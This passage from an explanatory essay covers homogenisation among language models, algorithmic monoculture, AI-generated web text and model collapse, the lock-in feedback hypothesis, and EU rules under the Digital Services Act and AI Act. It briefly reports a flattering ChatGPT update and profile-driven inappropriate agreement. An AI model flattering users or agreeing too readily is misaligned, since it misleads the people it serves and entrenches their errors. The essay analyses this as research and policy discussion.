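| Extra agreement if the same company made both models | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Extra agreement if both models are more accurate than average by one standard deviation | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

The last row suggests that better models are more alike, even when different companies make them. At Netflix, better prediction spread viewing over more titles because the system learned how people's tastes differed. But exam questions have the same correct answers for every model, so models trained to answer them may become more alike as they improve.

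But some wrong answers are more likely than others. Suppose each question has three wrong options, and three-quarters of errors go to one of them, with the rest split evenly between the other two. When two independent models were both wrong, they would then choose the same answer 0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125² = 59% of the time, almost exactly the Helm figure. Accurate models might also agree more when they are wrong, because they get the easy questions right and err only on questions where one wrong answer is especially common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on what one assumes independent models would do, and on which models and questions one includes.

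*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models are more similar to each other, using a measure that adjusts for accuracy. The trend held across subjects, so it is less likely to be a quirk of one set of questions.

Correlated forecasting errors are weaker evidence of sameness among AI models than they appear. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that errors by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. An error here is the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Because every forecaster's errors are measured against the same outcomes, they would correlate even if the forecasts were unrelated. If half the events happened and two forecasters independently picked random numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, their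 errors would have a correlation of 0.86.

### What shared mistakes cost

In economics and computer science, "algorithmic monoculture" means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) showed that this can lower the overall quality of decisions even if the algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces. Suppose two firms consider an excellent applicant. Each firm's staff would independently recognise her talent 70% of the time, while an algorithm would recognise it 80% of the time. If both firms use the algorithm, each makes better decisions, but the chance that at least one of them recognises her talent falls from 91% to 80%.

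Kim and colleagues simulated a job market to see whether using different models keeps the same applicants from being rejected by every firm. Each firm ranked real CVs for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, which is roughly the share that would get none from five or six independent firms.

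The comparison exaggerates the harm, because some people are unsuitable for the job and good judges should all reject them. Kim and colleagues also cite theoretical work in which applicants gain on average from monoculture, since those who get several offers can choose among them. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the greatest possible loss in one type of hiring market and concluded that monoculture didn't seem to pose a serious risk to overall welfare there.

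A shared system could be better than separate ones. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that everyone could share an algorithm that combines many others. In its simulations, this did slightly better than giving each firm a different algorithm. Both did better than having every firm use one individual algorithm, because they drew on more independent assessments.

Current language models may not be independent enough for this to work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a vote among 15 models. The majority was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted the others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns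 that counting the companies behind a set of models can overstate how varied the models are.

### Websites and the next models' training data

Assistants also change what people publish. In a sample of more than five million web pages, the share containing AI-generated text rose from almost nothing before 2022 to nearly 25% by August 2026, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). The low figure before 2022 suggests that the detection method seldom misclassified human writing as AI-generated. Such errors may be more common now if people have begun to write like assistants.

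AI-generated text was most common on the pages least central in the web's network of links, and least common on the most central pages. It was also rarer on government and university sites than on commercial ones. So although a quarter of pages contain AI-generated text, such text may not make up a quarter of what people read. That quarter also includes pages that are only partly AI-generated.

Assistants could push websites in this direction by making text cheaper to produce and by answering questions directly, which reduces the reward for producing it. Google's AI summaries, for example, already reduce clicks to outside websites. A publisher that loses readers this way might close, use AI to cut costs, or concentrate on material that a summary can't replace. The first two responses would leave a smaller share of the web written by people, but the page counts can't separate the effect of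 lost readers from that of cheaper text.

Companies train new models partly on text from the web, so text written by AI assistants can end up in the training data of later models. Researchers use the term "model collapse" for a loss of quality and variety when models train on other models' output. Suppose a model compares time to a candle in one text out of 100, and a new model trains on 100 of its texts. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the comparison, in which case the new model can't learn it from them. If the company also keeps the original human texts in the training data, the new model can still learn the comparison.

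Chance alone would remove only very rare ideas from a real training set. In a set of a billion texts, an idea that appears once has the same 37% chance of being lost. Variety would shrink much faster if each model exaggerated whatever was already common, for example by using a river in 80% of its metaphors when people use one in 50% of theirs.

Researchers disagree about how near this danger is. *Future of AI Models* (2025) measured rising similarity in large collections of text and predicted collapse after 2035. But that date comes from extending a curve, and the paper attributes the early part of the rise to older language software. Companies can also choose what to train on, and the central pages of the web still contain relatively little AI text.

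Yakura and colleagues argue that people have started to use the models' words themselves, so new human writing and speech are no longer the independent anchor for models that they are usually assumed to be. A company that removed every AI-generated page from its training data would still collect human speech that ChatGPT had influenced.

### The lock-in hypothesis

The feedback loop could affect beliefs as well as wording. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of people who each gather evidence about an unknown number and also consult the same assistant. The assistant learns its opinion from the users, but they treat that opinion as independent evidence. They therefore count their own views twice, and the assistant then learns from their updated views.

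Let M be the number of users, λ₁ the weight the assistant gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the assistant's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. The group is certain to settle on a false answer if

M λ₁ λ₂ > 1.

The left-hand side is the factor that multiplies confidence each time a belief passes from the users to the assistant and back. If it is 0.9, the belief returns weaker each time, and new evidence eventually leads everyone to the truth. If it is 1.1, an early belief counts for about 117 times as much after 50 round trips as it did at first. New evidence arrives at a steady rate and can't outweigh it, so any error the group began with becomes permanent. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push the factor above 1.

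In this formula, the number of users directly affects each person's beliefs. Doubling it can push everyone past the threshold even if nobody trusts the assistant more than before. But this depends on λ₁ staying the same as the audience grows. An assistant that averaged its users would give each a weight proportional to 1/M, and M would cancel out. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows. They leave out fact-checking, conversations between users, and anything the assistant learns from other sources.

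They then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, each starting with an opinion from a Reddit debate. Another copy summarised the group's opinions and presented itself as an authority. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the scale, even when opinions had started out divided. The researchers had told the 100 copies how far to trust the authority, so the simulation shows that such trust can lead to convergence, but it doesn't measure how much trust real users have.

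To test for the feedback loop among real users, Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations on a site that gave access to ChatGPT's models. They arranged the concepts in users' messages into a tree and measured variety by how far apart two random concepts lay, focusing on concepts related to morality, politics and religion. If the loop was at work, variety should have started to fall faster whenever the site switched to a model trained on newer human data.

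On the main measure, it did so at all three switches. But over the whole period, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures suggested less variety after a switch, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

Even the consistent result could have other explanations. A new model version differs from the old one in its abilities as well as its training data, and people may use it for different tasks. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and suggest that AI companies run randomised experiments, perhaps by giving some users the new version later than others.

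### Personalisation and requests for variety

Personalisation is an obvious remedy if sameness comes from everyone using the same assistant. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) uses simulations to compare three arrangements: a shared model that never changes, a shared model that learns from its users' writing, and personalised models. It finds that the three arrangements can lead to different levels of variety in the long run.

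Suppose one writer averages 12 words a sentence and another 24, and each moves halfway towards their assistant's style in every round. If both use a model that averages 16 words, they reach 14 and 20 after one round. If the model instead learns from the two of them and averages 18, they reach 15 and 21. The gap between them halves in both cases, so retraining changes the sentence length they converge on but not how fast they converge. If the assistant matched each writer's own style, the gap would stay at 12. If it aimed midway between each writer's style and the average of both, the gap would shrink to 9 after one round.

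Qiu and colleagues object that personalisation only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. In their formula, a personal assistant has one user, so the product of λ₁ and λ₂ must exceed 1. That requires much more trust than in a group of 100, but an assistant that learns from only one person might give that person's views a great deal of weight. As with flattery, an assistant that knows its user well can also agree too readily. Personalisation could therefore keep people different from one another while making each more certain of what they already believed.

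Users can also ask for variety. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five ways of rewording a request for a metaphor, such as telling the model to act as a poet who avoids clichés or to avoid what most models would say. Across 12 topics, the most effective versions reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be sorted by idea. Wording and style also became more varied. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, and many more answers were too unclear to sort. The researchers didn't test whether the metaphors were any good.

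Most people won't reword their requests, but a company could do it for them in the system prompt or change the training objective. The *Artificial Hivemind* study had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and compared their ratings with scores from reward models, which companies use to grade answers in training. The scores matched people's ratings less well when people considered the answers about equally good. A reward model that scores one of several equally good answers higher than the rest trains the assistant to give that answer to everyone.

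## European Union law: regulating by number of users or by capability

Regulators should concentrate on the most widely used services if distortion grows mainly with a system's share of attention, and on the most capable models if it grows mainly with model quality. The European Union has a law close to each approach. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online platforms and search engines, reserves its heaviest duties for services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The AI Act relies largely on the amount of computation used to train a model.

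### What the largest services must do

When a service passes 45 million users, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can designate it as a "very large online platform" or a "very large online search engine". By the end of August 2026 it had designated 28 services. Designation isn't a finding of wrongdoing, but a company that then breaks the rules can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue, according to Search Engine Journal. Several of the duties that come with designation relate to feedback loops.

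The company must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of its service and algorithms, including harm to elections, fundamental rights, minors and users' mental well-being. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the company must do this every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. A change like Facebook's 2018 ranking points would probably require such an assessment, but one based on ordinary pre-launch tests would miss how publishers adapt.

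Independent auditors must check that the company complies. Auditors can inspect things that experiments on users can't reveal, such as the weights in a ranking objective. For example, an auditor with access to Facebook's system could have noticed that emoji reactions counted for much more than the company had said publicly.

Vetted outside researchers can also request a company's data to study systemic risks, and other researchers have a right to whatever is publicly accessible on the service (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is using the right to request company data to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take clicks away from news sites. Such requests could produce the records of the whole feedback loop that Pedreschi and colleagues wanted. But researchers don't get a right to run experiments,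 so it would remain difficult to separate the system's influence from people's existing tastes.

A service that recommends content must offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling, the use of personal data to predict what someone is like or wants. This duty fits the theory that personalisation causes the harm, but much of the evidence suggests it would help less than expected. Switching off X's algorithm didn't detectably change users' opinions. A company could also meet the duty by listing whatever is most popular, which might concentrate demand more than personalisation does.

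### ChatGPT passes the threshold

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). It was the first AI chatbot designated as either a very large online search engine or a very large online platform. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million average monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, roughly 35% of the EU population. ChatGPT was already subject to the DSA's general rules for search engines. The additional duties apply by January 2027, four months after the Commission notified the company, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

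The figures in the table come from OpenAI. *ChatGPT search grows rapidly in Europe* (Digital Watch), *Searching for Answers* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) and *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* (OpenAI) report them for different dates.

| Period | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| Six months before October 2024 to March 2025 | 11.2 million |
| Six months to 31 March 2025 | 41.3 million |
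| Figure published in October 2025 | 120.4 million |
| Six months to 31 March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| Six months to 30 September 2026 | 185.6 million |

Between two reports, the user count went from just below the threshold of 45 million to well over twice that number. The Commission then took about ten months to decide whether ChatGPT was a search engine, and the law gave OpenAI another four months to comply. The heaviest duties will apply about 15 months after the first report above the threshold.

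OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, when ChatGPT's latest reported user count was 41.3 million. Even a regulator who acted immediately on every report would have had no grounds to designate ChatGPT before that launch. A risk assessment before a major change is meant to identify this kind of problem.

### Conversations without a search

It is less clear whether the new duties would cover such an update today. The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT qualifies as a search engine because it is a "hybrid service" that responds to prompts in several ways, including by searching the web, but many conversations involve no search. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) interprets the designation as covering the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information but not the part that converses.

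Vermeulen and Lemoine read the decision more broadly. It doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and the law requires OpenAI to assess risks from "related systems" as well as from the search engine. They see a case for treating the chat function as one of these systems. Even if that argument fails, they think the Commission can examine the model behind the search function, because its training affects which sources ChatGPT selects and how it presents them. They also note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service, which is a precedent for the narrower reading.

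The European Commission has said that designation gives it powers to investigate related systems "where applicable", which leaves open which related systems it can investigate. I expect this to matter a great deal, because most of the evidence of harm from assistants comes from conversations that don't need search.

 

Someone who asks ChatGPT for news about an election is using the search function, but someone who asks for a metaphor for time, or whether they were right in a quarrel with their sister, probably isn't.

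The category also depends on how a company packages its assistant. A Commission source told Agence Europe that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as the chatbot Grok is (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*). *Between Search and Platform* (2026) argues that ChatGPT has features of both categories, since it searches on request but also offers custom applications and continuing conversations. An assistant with 200 million users but no web search might fit neither category.

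The recommender option is hard to apply to an assistant too. A version of ChatGPT that ignored its memory of the user might qualify. It might also flatter people less, since profiles increased inappropriate agreement in the tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. But everyone who chose it would get answers from the same model, so it would not make those answers less alike.

### A threshold for computation

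The AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and which companies build into many products. Its strictest tier covers models with "systemic risk", whose makers must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 left the test for this tier in place. Under the current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model can enter the tier in two ways:

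- It has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (steps of arithmetic). Benchmarks and other evaluations can also establish this.
- The Commission decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of one) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 6 × (10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold of 10^25. A model with 120 billion parameters trained on the same text would need 1.08 × 10^25, just above the threshold.

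The second route takes a model's reach into account. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the seven criteria the Commission must consider. Five concern the model itself: its parameters, data, training computation, types of input and output, and performance on evaluations. The other two are the number of registered end-users, with no fixed threshold, and whether the model has a high impact on the EU's market because of its reach. The law presumes such an impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Reaching that number meets only one of the seven criteria, so it doesn't by itself put the model in the strict tier.

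Counting the businesses that use a model can reveal influence that a count of one app's users would miss. If 10,000 companies each build the same model into a service with 5,000 customers, up to 50 million people may be getting its answers, perhaps without knowing which model produced them.

The two laws also now overlap. The July amendments made the AI Office, part of the Commission, the sole supervisor under the AI Act of AI systems built into very large platforms and search engines (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The DSA's user count therefore helps decide who enforces the AI Act.

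### Computation and capability

The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, which gives the reasoning behind the rule, calls computation "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and says the threshold should change as algorithms improve.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Kaplan added that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A developer can therefore produce a leading model with less computation than outsiders had assumed. But 10^26 operations is ten times the EU threshold, so this figure doesn't establish which of the models exceed it.

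Suppose better methods cut the computation needed to train a model of a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 9 × 10^25 operations today would take 10^25 in two years and about 3 × 10^24 in three, when the presumption would no longer apply to it. The Commission can lower the threshold to account for such improvements. But the law defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so by then the same ability might not count as high-impact anyway, however many people were using the model.

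Other measures of capability also have gaps. Kaplan was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies set common limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. Loss reflects improvements from better algorithms as well as from more computation. However, it doesn't reflect the later stage of reinforcement learning, where OpenAI added its reward for users' approval, so two assistants with the same loss could differ greatly in how much they flatter people.

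### Systems that slip past one rule or both

The invented services below show where the two numbers disagree. Each assistant includes web search, so that the DSA could apply to it.

| Service | Over 45 million EU users? | Over 10^25 training operations? |
|---|---|---|
| Video site that ranks by popularity, 60 million users | Yes | No |
| Assistant with a small model, 100 million users | Yes | No |
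| Assistant with a very large model, 2 million users | No | Yes |
| Five assistants with similar small models, 30 million different users each | No | No |

The case in the first row is the hardest for a compute threshold to cover. A popularity ranking like Music Lab's can concentrate demand with almost no computation, and because it isn't a general-purpose model, the AI Act's strict tier wouldn't apply to it at any threshold. The second row could become common if companies give free users a smaller, cheaper model, because the most widely used model would then not be the most capable one.

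Neither rule covers the five assistants in the last row, although together they have 150 million users. Because models from different companies often give similar answers, those users might become about as alike as the customers of one large firm.

A user count also gives equal weight to everyone who uses a service in a given month. Suppose 50 million people each ask one assistant two questions a month, while 20 million people each ask another assistant 300. The first answers 100 million questions a month and the second answers 6 billion, but only the first passes the threshold. The count does not distinguish someone who checks an answer elsewhere from someone who lets an agent act on it. The Google Shopping calculation needed both a share and an effect on clicks, and a user count is at best a rough guide to the share.

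### Two workable rules

Regulators can't wait for a perfect measure, and they use a threshold only to decide which companies deserve closer attention. A developer can estimate training computation before training begins, so the duties can apply before anyone uses the model. This matters most for dangers that don't require many users, such as help with a cyberattack, where one capable user may be enough. Evaluating the finished model would measure capability more directly, but it happens later, and the result depends on which tests the evaluator chooses.

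For feedback loops, the number of users is a better trigger for regulation than capability, because popularity bias, content shift and homogenisation all involve many people. Companies already publish their user numbers every six months, and a regulator can act on them without understanding the algorithm or proving harm. Small firms avoid the cost of audits. Once a service is regulated, risk assessments and data access can address what the user count doesn't measure, including the ranking objective and the effect of each exposure.

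The main weakness of regulating by number of users is delay, as ChatGPT's growth shows. The Commission could shorten the delay by deciding in advance which kinds of assistant the law covers. Similar models from different firms are a harder problem. A regulator could add their users together, but it would first need a test for when two models are similar enough to count as one, and researchers still disagree about how to measure similarity.
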